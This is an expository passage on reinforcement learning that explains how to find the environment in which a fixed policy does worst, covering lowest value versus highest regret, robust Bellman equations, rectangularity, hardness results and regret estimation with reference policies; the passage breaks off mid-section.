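# Finding the environment in which a policy performs worst when only simulators are available

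## What counts as the worst environment for a policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. A policy that does well in the environments where developers test it, which are often simulated, may do badly in others. For example, a walking robot that copes with dry concrete may fall when doing the same task on ice. To find such weaknesses before deployment, developers can search a set of environments for the one in which the policy does worst. They need to define "worst", and the two usual definitions can lead to different choices. The search also depends on what developers can do with each environment, since many exist only as programs to run.

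### Environments, policies and value

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the cells of a maze, say), a set of actions (steps north, south, east and west) and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Two mazes with the same cells and goal are different environments if their transition functions differ, for example if one has a slippery floor where a step north leads east one time in five.

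A policy π maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Running it for one episode from a starting state yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The episode's return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later rewards less weight. Returns vary from run to run because transitions are random, so the value V(M, π) of policy π in environment M is defined as the expected return. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards between 0 and 1. Under that convention, value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. A reward's weight halves about every 7 steps at γ = 0.9 and about every 69 steps at γ = 0.99.

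Write V\*(M) for the best value that any policy achieves in M. Regret is the shortfall from it:

R(M, π) = V\*(M) − V(M, π).

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, define a policy's worst-case regret as its largest regret in any of a finite set of candidate environments. These environments share their states, actions and discount factor but may differ in their transition functions.

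The benchmark for regret depends on which policies "any policy" includes. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) measures a policy against the best member of a given class, which need not contain an optimal policy. Narrowing the class can lower the benchmark but not raise it, and a tested policy from outside the class could even have negative regret. In work on learning algorithms, regret usually means a running total. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) adds up the shortfall over K episodes while the algorithm changes its policy. A tested policy does not change, so its regret is one number per environment.

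### What the searcher can do with an environment

In the most favorable case, the transition function is written out, with every probability given as a number. The value of a fixed policy then solves a system of linear equations, one per state, and the standard procedure, value iteration, approximates V\*(M) with an error that shrinks by a factor of γ each round. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats finding an optimal policy in a known model as a purely computational problem, with no statistics involved.

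Without the probabilities, the next best thing is what theorists call a generative model, a sampler that accepts any state and action and returns a random next state with its reward. It removes the need to explore, because the searcher can sample from a remote state without first finding a way there. In practice it is hard to supply. Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, point out that the caller would have to know which states exist, such as which combinations of position and velocity a robot arm can physically have, or which images are valid frames of a video game.

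Many simulators only let the user start an episode from a state the program draws, then act until the desired state turns up. Others offer a middle level of access, called local access, which also lets the user save a state and return to it later. Yin and colleagues report that on Deep Sea, a benchmark task that is hard to explore, many learning programs earned zero reward when they could only start new episodes, but solved the task easily once they could return to states whose value was still uncertain.

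Start-only episodes are enough to estimate one of the two terms in the regret formula, V(M, π), because the tested policy's average return approaches it over many runs. They can't be used to estimate the other term, V\*(M), as directly, because it is a maximum over policies that nobody has trained yet.

The structure of the set of environments also limits the search. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses environments with free parameters, such as the positions of obstacles, so a search can move one obstacle and see whether the policy does worse. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers a more flexible case, in which the designer picks the transition probabilities separately for each state and action and can build a bad environment state by state. It also covers arbitrary sets,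 for which its algorithm has to train policies in each environment and compare the results. A list of simulators with no parameters to vary is such a set. The searcher can't infer anything about one simulator from results on another without some outside reason to think the two are alike.

### Lowest value and highest regret

In an example with three mazes, returns are scaled so that 1 is the highest return possible in any maze. A wall blocks the goal in maze A, so no policy can collect more than a small reward near the start. The goals in mazes B and C are reachable.

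| Maze | Value of the tested policy | Best achievable value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (goal walled off) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A search for the lowest value returns maze A, where the tested policy does as well as any policy could, whereas a search for the highest regret returns maze B, where the tested policy gets less than half of the achievable value.

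A search for low value tends to choose environments like A whenever the set contains some in which no policy can do well. Dennis and colleagues describe this effect in maze generation, where a program rewarded for lowering a navigating agent's return can succeed by putting the goal out of reach. Under regret, an unreachable goal scores zero, so the program is rewarded instead for building mazes that are hard but solvable. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case. If the choice of environments is unrestricted, one in which all rewards are zero trivially attains the minimum, so the paper uses regret. Both criteria predate reinforcement learning. Dennis and colleagues trace the rule of maximising the lowest value to Abraham Wald and the rule of minimising the largest regret to Leonard Savage.

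The environment with the lowest value is still worth finding. Someone who must deploy a robot in every building on a list wants to know how badly it can perform, including in a building where every robot fails. Regret is low in that building because it measures how much a better policy could have gained. This makes regret the right target for finding faults in the policy but a poor one for predicting losses.

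How far the two criteria can disagree depends on how much V\* varies across the set. If the best achievable values of any two candidates differ by at most d, the regret of the lowest-value environment is within d of the highest regret. This is because the tested policy's value cannot fall between the lowest-value environment and the highest-regret one, so regret can rise only if V\* rises, which it does by at most d. In the mazes, d is 0.8, which allows a large gap in regret, and the actual gap is 0.5. Removing infeasible environments, those in which no policy reaches a stated minimum return, shrinks d. Without maze A, both criteria pick B.

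Adding a constant c to every reward in one environment with an infinite horizon raises both V and V\* by c/(1 − γ). This leaves regret unchanged but may change the ranking of environments by value. Multiplying the rewards of one environment by a constant changes both value and regret, so neither criterion is meaningful across environments whose rewards are in different units.

### Three problems with similar formulas

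The search for a bad environment is easy to confuse with two other problems that also combine a choice of environment with a choice of policy. The following example distinguishes the three. A policy opens one of two doors. A reward of 1 is behind the left door in environment L and behind the right door in environment R, and the policy cannot observe which environment it is in.

The worst environment for a fixed policy π is the M that maximizes its regret, R(M, π). If the policy always opens the left door, the worst environment is R, where its regret is 1.

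Suppose instead that someone re-optimises the policy for each environment. The task becomes min over M of max over π of V(M, π), a search for the environment in which the best policy earns the least. The best policy earns 1 in both L and R, so neither is worse than the other. Regret cannot rank environments here because it is zero in all of them by construction. Lutz and colleagues study a case between one policy for all environments and one for each, in which a planner prepares k policies and selects among them once the environment is known. Across their benchmarks, going from one policy to two reduced worst-case regret the most, often to near zero.

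Training against the worst case means solving min over π of max over M of R(M, π). The policy is chosen first, then the environment that maximizes its regret. Always opening the same door gives a worst-case regret of 1. Opening each door with probability one half gives a regret of 0.5 in both environments, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret.

The criterion matters in training too. If maze A is in the set, no policy has a lowest value above 0.1, so a policy that earns 0.1 in every maze ties with one that earns 0.9 in maze B. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows that training for the lowest value can produce a policy that competently pursues the wrong goal when some situations have a low achievable return. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimising worst-case regret yields a policy that succeeds wherever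 success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that outcomes divide into successes and failures, with a gap between the groups wider than the spread within either. Such a policy's regret stays below the gap in every environment, whereas a policy that fails in a solvable environment has regret at least as large as the gap.

Training a policy to minimize worst-case regret is also computationally much harder than finding the worst environment for a fixed policy. If the probabilities are written out and the set of environments is finite, the searcher can solve each environment once, evaluate the fixed policy there, and take the largest difference between the optimal value and the policy's value. Lutz and colleagues prove that finding one deterministic, memoryless policy with the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it in time polynomial in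 the size of the problem. Their proof turns a logical formula into a set of environments in which a zero-regret policy exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

### When one environment is enough

For a fixed policy, no mixture of environments is worse than the worst single environment. If each environment M has a weight β(M), and the weights sum to 1, the expected regret is the sum of β(M) R(M, π). This is a weighted average of the regrets, so it can't exceed the largest of them. For example, weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on mazes A, B and C give an expected regret of 0.28, while putting all the weight on B gives 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this in general and call the weighted average "Bayesian regret". *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the same name for a sum over guesses at the reward function.

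Their proof assumes that the searcher may put all the weight on one environment. If a rule capped each weight at one half, the worst permitted distribution would split the weight evenly between B and C, giving an expected regret of 0.3. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014) consider related restrictions in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*. They admit only distributions under which a chosen statistic of the environments has a stated average.

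Mixing environments becomes necessary when the policy can adapt to the distribution. In the two-door example, let b be the weight on L. A policy that opens the left door with probability p has expected regret b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p. For fixed p, this is linear in b, so it is highest at b = 0 or b = 1, where all the weight is on one environment. If the policy's designer knows b, the best response is to open the door more likely to hide the reward, and the expected regret falls to the smaller of b and 1 − b. That is zero when b is 0 or 1 and peaks at one half when b is one half, so the worst distribution has to include both environments.

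Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the pattern holds for finite sets of environments with a finite horizon, provided that policies may randomise. The largest expected regret that a distribution can force on a designer who knows the distribution equals the smallest worst-case regret that a policy can guarantee. In the door example, both are 0.5. Under the worst distribution, at least two best responses tie, and the policy with the smallest worst-case regret mixes them. A single best response may not guarantee that regret. For example, "always left" is optimal against even weights but has regret 1 in environment R.

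They also computed the solutions for small random environments with five-step episodes. With two environments, the mixed policy had the same expected regret regardless of how the environments were weighted. In trials with 16 environments, its worst-case regret was well below that of the policy optimal for uniform weights. They leave open whether the equality holds for infinite families of environments.

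All of this depends on the policy not knowing which environment it is in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the policy observe the environment, so its average regret equals the best achievable average value minus the average value it earns. In the doors example, a policy that could see the reward would open the right door each time and have no regret under any weights. A policy that cannot see it earns at most 0.5 on average under even weights, although 1 is achievable in each environment separately.

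## How the worst case is computed when transition probabilities are known

A searcher who knows the transition probabilities can calculate the worst case without running any episodes. The candidate environments form an uncertainty set, which is a set of transition functions described mathematically, for example by a permitted range for each probability. The theory of robust Markov decision processes provides methods for finding the member of this set under which a fixed policy has the lowest value. The main method works for value but doesn't carry over directly to regret.

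### The robust Bellman equation

Under a single known transition function, the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation. The robust version replaces the expected value of the next state with the lowest expectation that the uncertainty set permits:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · [ r(s, a) + γ · min Σₛ′ p(s′) v(s′) ], with the minimum over all p in U(s, a).

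Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and U(s, a) contains the next-state distributions that the set permits after that action. Each state-action pair has its own minimum, attained by a distribution that puts as much probability as the set allows on next states with low v. Because v appears on both sides, the usual way to solve the equation is to guess v, compute the right-hand side, and repeat with the result as the next guess.

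This converges because each round multiplies the error by at most γ. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d at every state. The probabilities in any distribution p sum to 1, so the two expectations under p also differ by at most d. The two minima do too, because both are taken over the same distributions. After multiplication by γ, the new guesses differ by at most γd. If one guess is the true solution, which a round leaves unchanged, this difference is the other guess's error. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a first guess of zero, the error falls below 0.01 within 66 rounds at γ = 0.9 and within 917 at γ = 0.99.

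*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains why the solution is the worst-case value by treating the choice of transitions as a decision problem. In each state, an imaginary opponent chooses one of the permitted next-state distributions, and its reward is minus the policy's reward. The opponent's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, so value iteration solves it. The calculation also yields the worst environment, because the minimising distributions for all the states together form a transition function that is worst from every starting state. Stopping early makes this environment less exact. If v is within ε of the solution, the policy's value in the environment obtained from v is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the worst, which is 0.18 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

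For example, suppose a machine yields a reward of 1 per step while it works. After each step it fails permanently with probability q, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3. A failed machine has value 0, so with γ = 0.9 the equation for a working machine is v = 1 + 0.9 · min (1 − q)v. The minimum is at q = 0.3, which gives v = 1/(1 − 0.63) = 2.70. At q = 0.1 the value would be 5.26. Iteration from v = 0 gives 1, 1.63, 2.03 and 2.28 in the first four rounds.

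### Rectangularity

The equation uses the worst distribution at each state and action separately, so it is only correct if every combination of these distributions belongs to the uncertainty set. This assumption is called rectangularity, because a rectangle, unlike a circle, contains every combination of its x and y coordinates. If a set is rectangular, copying the probabilities at some states from one of its transition functions and at the remaining states from another always gives a transition function that is also in the set.

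Rectangularity has two versions. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, which the equation above assumes, transition probabilities are chosen independently for every state-action pair. Under s-rectangularity, they are chosen independently for each state, but the choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. In the earlier example with two doors, let the next state represent what is behind the opened door. The set is s-rectangular because only one state is uncertain. It isn't (s, a)-rectangular because the reward is always behind one of the doors, and independent choices for each action would allow both to be empty. A policy that opens each door with probability one half earns 0.5 in the original set, but 0 in the worst case if both doors can be empty. For s-rectangular sets, the minimum moves outside the sum over actions, and the convergence argument still holds.

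Coupling between states is a bigger problem for the robust Bellman equation. Suppose a robot makes one delivery along a sloping corridor and another on the way back. The slope helps in one direction and hinders in the other, so the first delivery succeeds with probability x and the second with probability 1 − x. Each success earns a reward of 1, without discounting, so the expected total is x + (1 − x) = 1 for every x. The robust Bellman equation minimizes over x separately in each state. It therefore uses x = 0 on the way out and x = 1 on the way back, which gives a total of 0 but would require a corridor that runs uphill in both directions.

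Making the choices separately means searching a larger set, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original, so the result can't be above the true worst value. It is a valid lower bound, but the environment that attains it may not be one of the candidates.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares a ball of transition functions with the smallest rectangular set around it and shows that the ratio of their volumes grows exponentially with the number of states. In the same way, a ball inside a cube fills 52% of it in three dimensions but only 0.25% in ten. The rest of the cube is mostly corners, which correspond to environments that deviate strongly at many states at once. The volume ratio alone doesn't determine how far the computed value drops, because that also depends on whether the policy visits those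 states.

Rectangularity doesn't determine how much computation each inner minimisation takes. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and Chatterjee, 2026) studies policy iteration, which solves for the values under one transition function exactly, switches to the distributions that are worst given those values, and repeats. For a fixed policy, the paper proves strongly polynomial bounds, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The bounds cover (s, a)-rectangular sets that limit either the total change in the probabilities (L₁) or the largest single change (L∞). The paper proves hardness results for distances in between, such as the Euclidean one, but value iteration can still approximate the worst value for these.

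### Hardness without rectangularity

General uncertainty sets probably have no such shortcut. Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that finding the worst value of a fixed policy is NP-hard, even if the set is convex (it contains all mixtures of its members). The proof starts from the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a network of one-way roads allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

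Each town becomes a state, and the policy has only one action. The uncertainty set contains the transition functions that use only existing roads and for which the probabilities of entering each town from all the towns sum to 1. The policy earns 1 whenever it is in the starting town, so the worst transition function makes its returns there as late as possible. Because of the condition on entering probabilities, the transition probabilities of different states can't be chosen independently, and the average time between visits is at most n steps, where n is the number of towns. The value is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and equals this bound only if every return takes exactly n steps, which requires a round trip through all the towns. With ten towns and γ = 0.9, the worst value is about 1.54 if such a trip exists and higher if not. A fast method for computing worst values would therefore also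 solve the road problem.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that s-rectangular uncertainty sets are tractable but general ones are not. According to Kumar and colleagues, the proof for general sets turns an integer program (an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers) with m constraints into an uncertainty set with m linear constraints. Even approximating the worst value of a fixed policy is therefore NP-hard.

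The hardness result extends to regret with a small addition to the road example. In the original example, regret is always zero because the policy has no choice to make. If we add an exit from the starting town that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, no policy can do better than leaving at once, so V\* is 1/(1 − γ) under every transition function. A tested policy that never leaves therefore has its highest regret under exactly the transition functions that give it the lowest value.

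Finding the strategy with the smallest worst-case "parametric regret", which is regret with unknown parameters in place of an unknown environment, is NP-hard. Like the theorem of Lutz and colleagues, this result is about choosing a policy, not about finding the worst environment for a given one. Finding the worst environment in a short list of fully specified ones remains easy. The difficulty comes from sets that are defined by a few constraints but contain far too many environments to enumerate.

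The hardness proofs don't cover some non-rectangular sets. Kumar and colleagues study the ball of all transition functions whose total distance from a central one, the nominal transition function, is at most β. The states are coupled because any deviation at one state leaves less of β for the others. But for each fixed division of β among the states and actions, the resulting set is rectangular, so the ball is a union of infinitely many rectangular sets. The integer-program proof needs many constraints, so it doesn't apply to the ball, which has only one. That doesn't by itself provide a fast algorithm, but *Non-Rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets*, which develops the same idea, claims the first polynomial-time one.

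For non-rectangular sets, *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) proposes a randomised search that follows the slope of the value downhill with added noise. It notes that the sets that make the best use of limited data are often not rectangular, so this difficult case is also important in practice.

### Why regret resists state-by-state computation

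Even in a rectangular set, the method for finding the worst-case value fails for regret, because both terms of regret, V\*(M) and V(M, π), depend on the same transition function. A change that lowers the tested policy's value may lower the best achievable value by as much.

Suppose a door opens with probability y, anywhere from 0 to 1, and has a reward of 1 behind it. An episode starts in one of two rooms with equal probability, and there is no discounting. From room 1, the tested policy reaches the door half the time, although a better policy would always reach it. From room 2, the tested policy always goes to the door, although a side exit gives a guaranteed reward of 0.6.

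| Door | Regret from room 1 | Regret from room 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opens (y = 0) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Always opens (y = 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Separate worst choice for each room | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

The highest regret that any single y produces is 0.3. Choosing y separately for each room gives 0.55, even though the set is rectangular, with the door as its only uncertain state. This problem does not arise when finding the lowest value, because y = 0 is worst from both rooms. For regret, the worst y depends on how the policy reached the door and what it could have done instead. At the door itself, regret is zero for every y because there is nothing left to decide. A calculation that works backward from the door and keeps one regret number per state therefore has no basis for choosing y.

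Another option is to compute the highest V\* and the lowest V in the set separately and subtract. Extended value iteration, which is also used for Bayesian regret, computes the highest V\* by choosing transitions along with actions. The difference is an upper bound on regret, but the two values may come from different environments. In the example, the highest V\* is 1, at y = 1, and the lowest V is 0, at y = 0, so the bound is 1, while the true maximum regret is 0.3.

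### Fixed and changing environments

So far, the worst environment has stayed the same for the whole episode. Much of the literature instead lets the transition function change at every step. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) call these the static and dynamic models and remark that many applications need the static one. For example, an aircraft controller must handle aircraft of different masses and shapes, but these don't vary from one moment to the next.

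The two models give the same worst value if the set is rectangular and the policy is memoryless, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state. The imaginary opponent then faces an ordinary decision problem. Such a problem always has an optimal strategy that makes the same choice on every visit to a state, so being able to change the transitions doesn't help the opponent.

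Without rectangularity, the equality can fail even for a memoryless policy. In the sloping corridor, the total is 1 when x is fixed, but it can drop to 0 if the slope can reverse while the robot is at the far end. The robust Bellman equation gives the correct worst case when the slope can change, but not when it is fixed.

The equality also fails in the other direction when the policy has memory. Grand-Clément analyses what amounts to a repeated version of the two-door problem, in which the policy returns to the doors every second step. A policy with memory can open a door at random the first time, see whether the reward was there, and then keep opening the door that had it. With γ = 0.9, the worst values are as follows.

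| Policy | Reward stays behind one door | Reward may move |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a random door each time | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Remembers the first result | 4.29 | 0.45 |

If the reward moves to the other door after the first round, the policy with memory opens the wrong door in every later round. Anyone testing this policy must decide whether it will face a fixed or a changing environment, because a worst-case calculation for changing environments would rank it below random choice.

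### What survives with one nominal simulator

Solving the robust Bellman equation requires the next-state probabilities, which a simulator doesn't provide. But if the uncertainty set surrounds the simulator's own transition function (the nominal one), samples from that simulator can be enough. For several kinds of set, the inner minimum has a formula that involves only the nominal distribution, so the searcher can estimate it from samples.

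The simplest case is the contamination set, in which an arbitrary next state replaces the simulator's with probability δ. The minimum expectation of v is then (1 − δ) times the nominal expectation plus δ times the lowest v of any state. With a nominal failure probability of 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the machine keeps working with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 per step, so its worst value is 2.84. A total variation set allows up to δ of the probability to move between next states. With δ = 0.2, the failure probability can rise from 0.1 to 0.3, and the worst value is again 2.70.

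*Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal, 2025) works out how many samples this takes. The contamination formula is linear in the nominal probabilities, so a sample average estimates it without bias. The formulas for total variation and for Wasserstein distance (which measures how far probability has to move between states) aren't linear, and plugging in sample frequencies gives a biased estimate. A known remedy combines estimates from samples of different sizes to cancel the bias, but it needs infinitely many samples in expectation. Xu and colleagues cap the sample size and show that the remaining bias shrinks exponentially as they raise the cap. Their method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach an error of ε.

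Their result is for the undiscounted long-run average reward per step, and it assumes that the policy can get from any state to any other under every transition function in the set. The machine violates this assumption because it never recovers from a failure. Its long-run average reward is also zero for every q above zero, so it would be the same for q = 0.1 and q = 0.3.

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) keeps the discounting and uses recorded transitions, which may come from a different policy. Its uncertainty set allows each nominal probability to rise or fall by at most a factor of Λ. The minimum in the robust Bellman equation is then 1/Λ times the nominal expectation of v, plus (1 − 1/Λ) times the nominal average of v over the worst 1/(Λ + 1) of next states. For the machine with Λ = 3, the worst quarter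 of outcomes averages 0.6v, and the sum is 0.3v + 0.4v = 0.7v. This corresponds to a failure probability of 0.3 and again gives 2.70.

The estimation error falls with the square root of the number of transitions, and the method provides confidence intervals. The method has to estimate how often the policy would visit each state in the worst environment. This is difficult even if the tested policy generated the data, because the policy would visit different states in that environment. In every environment in the set, a transition with nominal probability zero keeps probability zero, whatever the value of Λ, so if the nominal machine never fails, the calculation leaves out failures.

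The guarantee also depends on the size of the set. Wiesemann and colleagues build their set from observed transitions so that it contains the true parameters with a chosen probability 1 − β, and the worst-case value then holds with at least that confidence. If the searcher picks δ or Λ by judgment, the guarantee covers only the environments in the resulting set.

This theory doesn't fit an arbitrary list of simulators because it relies on known distances between transition functions, which a list doesn't include. Even when known, these distances may be useless. For example, two deterministic simulators of a robot with slightly different friction produce different next states after almost every action. Their total variation distance is then 1, the maximum, and no finite Λ relates them. A total variation set large enough to cover both would permit every transition function.

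A list of candidate environments isn't rectangular either. Zouitine and colleagues, whose incremental worst-case search builds such a list, note that this is true even when the list is drawn from a rectangular set. If two environments differ at each of 40 state-action pairs, the rectangular set they generate has 2⁴⁰ members, about a trillion, and all but the original two are mixtures that nobody proposed as candidates. The policy's lowest value in that set is a lower bound on its value in both originals but doesn't determine which is worse, so the searcher still has to run the policy in each simulator and, for regret, estimate V\* there.

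## Estimating regret by training a reference policy in each environment

Reinforcement learning algorithms can train a policy in a simulator whose transition probabilities are unknown. A searcher can therefore estimate V\*(M) by training a new policy, called the reference policy, in environment M and measuring its average return. Subtracting the tested policy's average return in M gives an estimate of regret.

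### The basic procedure

Given a tested policy π and a candidate set of simulators, the searcher does the following:

1. Take an environment M from the candidate set.
2. Train a reference policy in M to maximise value there.
3. Run the reference policy in M for a number of fresh episodes and average the returns.
4. Run π in M in the same way and average its returns.
5. Subtract the average for π from the average for the reference policy.
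6. Repeat for every other candidate and return the environment with the largest difference.

Suppose the reference policies average 0.10, 0.85 and 0.78 in mazes A, B and C from the earlier example, and the tested policy averages 0.10, 0.41 and 0.70. The estimated regrets are 0, 0.44 and 0.08, so the procedure returns maze B. The true regret in B is 0.5. The estimate is lower mostly because the reference policy reached only 0.85 when 0.9 was achievable. Such a shortfall can only lower the estimate, so apart from noise in the rollouts, the estimate is a lower bound on regret.

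The reference policy trains in M alone and may specialise in it, which follows from the definition of V\*(M). High regret in M therefore means that a specialist in M would earn more there, but it doesn't show whether one policy could match the specialists in all the candidates. In the two-door example, a reference policy trained in environment R learns to open the right door, and even the policy with the smallest worst-case regret earns 0.5 less than it in R.

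Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, used this procedure within a training algorithm. For each environment, they trained an "evaluator" policy with the same learning settings as the policy they wanted to make robust. They used the evaluator's return to determine whether the environment was feasible and, in a comparison method, to estimate regret. Their test cases included three simulated robots that random forces push sideways. To find which force distributions were feasible, they laid an 11 × 11 grid over the distribution's two parameters, trained seven evaluators at each grid point and averaged their returns.

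The searcher can skip training if suitable reference policies already exist. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) looked for weaknesses in TiZero, a football-playing system that had trained for 45 days. The environments were football matches with different starting positions for the players and the ball. The reference policies were 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots that came with the game. Every policy played against TiZero and scored 1 for a goal, −1 for conceding one and 0 otherwise. The estimated regret was the reference policy's score minus TiZero's score against itself, averaged over four repetitions.

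These reference policies don't need to be good overall. If a weak one reliably beats TiZero from some position, TiZero is making a mistake there, and its true regret is at least as large as the difference. Samvelyan and colleagues found such positions near the opponent's goal, and others from which TiZero scored own goals. But a fixed pool cannot reveal a mistake that all its members share, whereas a policy trained in that environment might.

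### When the reward function is also uncertain

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the fullest statement of the procedure, as its Algorithm 5. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. Demonstrations in one environment often leave the reward function ambiguous. For example, an expert who always walks to the nearest goal gives no information about goals further away. The learner therefore chooses the environment for each new demonstration, looking for the one in which acting on its current estimate of the reward would lead to the most regret.

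Algorithm 5 starts from a set of simulators, k guesses at the reward function, r₁ to r_k, and a single best guess g. For each environment it performs these steps:

1. Train a policy π_g to maximise value under g.
2. For each guess rᵢ, estimate the value of π_g under rᵢ, train a reference policy on rᵢ, and subtract the value of π_g from that of the reference policy.
3. Add up the k differences.

It returns the environment with the largest sum.

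The search retrains the tested policy in every environment, so it actually tests the reward estimate. If the reward function were known, g and the guesses would be the same, π_g would match the reference policy, and the regret would be zero everywhere. To test a fixed policy, the searcher replaces π_g with that policy. With a single known reward function, Algorithm 5 then reduces to the basic procedure.

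### Bayesian regret

Write V_r(M, π) and V\*_r(M) for V(M, π) and V\*(M) under reward function r. The Bayesian regret of π is its expected regret when r follows the learner's belief about the reward function:

B(M, π) = E[ V\*_r(M) − V_r(M, π) ].

If the k guesses are equally likely, this is the sum in Algorithm 5 divided by k, so both rank the environments in the same order.

The formula simplifies because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. Let d(s) be the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits discounted. If the reward depends only on the state, then V_r(M, π) is the sum over states of d(s) r(s). The visits depend on M and π but not on r, so averaging over reward functions only replaces r(s) with its mean, r̄(s). The average value of π is therefore its value under the mean reward function:

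B(M, π) = E[ V\*_r(M) ] − V_r̄(M, π).

The policy appears only in the second term. Bayesian regret is thus smallest for the policy with the highest value under r̄, which gives

min over π of B(M, π) = E[ V\*_r(M) ] − V\*_r̄(M).

The smallest Bayesian regret is the average of the optimal values minus the optimal value under the average reward. It cannot be negative, because no policy beats the best policy for a given r. It equals the average amount an agent in M would gain from learning the true reward function before acting.

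*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the smallest Bayesian regret is zero in every candidate environment, a policy trained on the mean reward is optimal in all of them under every reward function that is possible under the belief. If the true reward function is among these, the learner needs no more demonstrations.

### Two goals and three mazes

Suppose a maze has two possible goals, A and B, and only one of them is real. The first visit to the real goal earns 1, and the other earns nothing. The learner considers both equally likely, and γ = 0.9, so a reward after n steps is worth 0.9ⁿ. Under the mean reward function, each goal pays 0.5. There are three candidate mazes:

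- **Side by side.** A is five steps from the start and B is the next cell, so the shortest route to B can pass through A.
- **Separated by a wall.** Each goal is five steps from the start, but a wall lies between them, and getting from one to the other takes ten steps.
- **Sealed in.** Walls surround the agent, which cannot reach either goal.

In the side-by-side maze, the optimal value is 0.9⁵ = 0.590 if A is real and 0.9⁶ = 0.531 if B is real, an average of 0.561. Under the mean reward, the agent visits A and then B, which earns 0.5 × 0.590 + 0.5 × 0.531, also 0.561. In the maze with the wall, the optimal value is 0.590 for either goal. An agent that doesn't know which goal is real has to try one and then walk around to the other, arriving after 15 steps. It therefore earns 0.5 × 0.590 + 0.5 × 0.206 = 0.398.

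| Maze | Average of the optimal values | Optimal value under the mean reward | Smallest Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0 |
| Separated by a wall | 0.590 | 0.398 | 0.192 |
| Sealed in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The search returns the maze with the wall, where an expert has to turn one way or the other, which reveals the real goal. The sealed maze, where a demonstration would be useless, scores zero for the same reason as the earlier maze with a walled-off goal. The side-by-side maze also scores zero, because the agent can earn a good return there but knowing the real goal would not increase it.

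*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* ran a larger version of this example, with three goals, strips of lava to avoid, and obstacles that the learner could place. After three rounds with two demonstrations each, the learner had located all three goals. It did not locate all three when the expert always used the same maze or when the program placed obstacles at random, which sometimes walled the expert in.

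### When the best guess is not the mean

The simplified formula doesn't require evaluating the tested policy separately under each guess, because the value reached by training under r̄ gives the second term. Algorithm 5 includes these evaluations because its best guess g is generally not the mean of the guesses. In the paper's larger experiments, each rᵢ is fitted to the demonstrations from one environment, while g is fitted jointly to all the demonstrations. The policy π_g is then optimal for g, but its Bayesian regret depends on its value under each guess.

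Suppose that g in the maze example gives the full reward to goal A and none to B, although the two guesses still disagree. A policy trained on g walks to A and doesn't go on to B, because doing so earns nothing during training. It earns 0.590 if A is real and nothing if B is real, an average of 0.295. Its Bayesian regret is 0.561 − 0.295 = 0.266 in the side-by-side maze and 0.590 − 0.295 = 0.295 in the maze with the wall. Skipping the evaluations and subtracting the value that training reached under g, 0.590 in both mazes, would give about −0.03 and 0. Regret cannot be negative, and the zero would make the worst environment appear to have no regret.

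The Bayesian regret of π_g splits into two parts:

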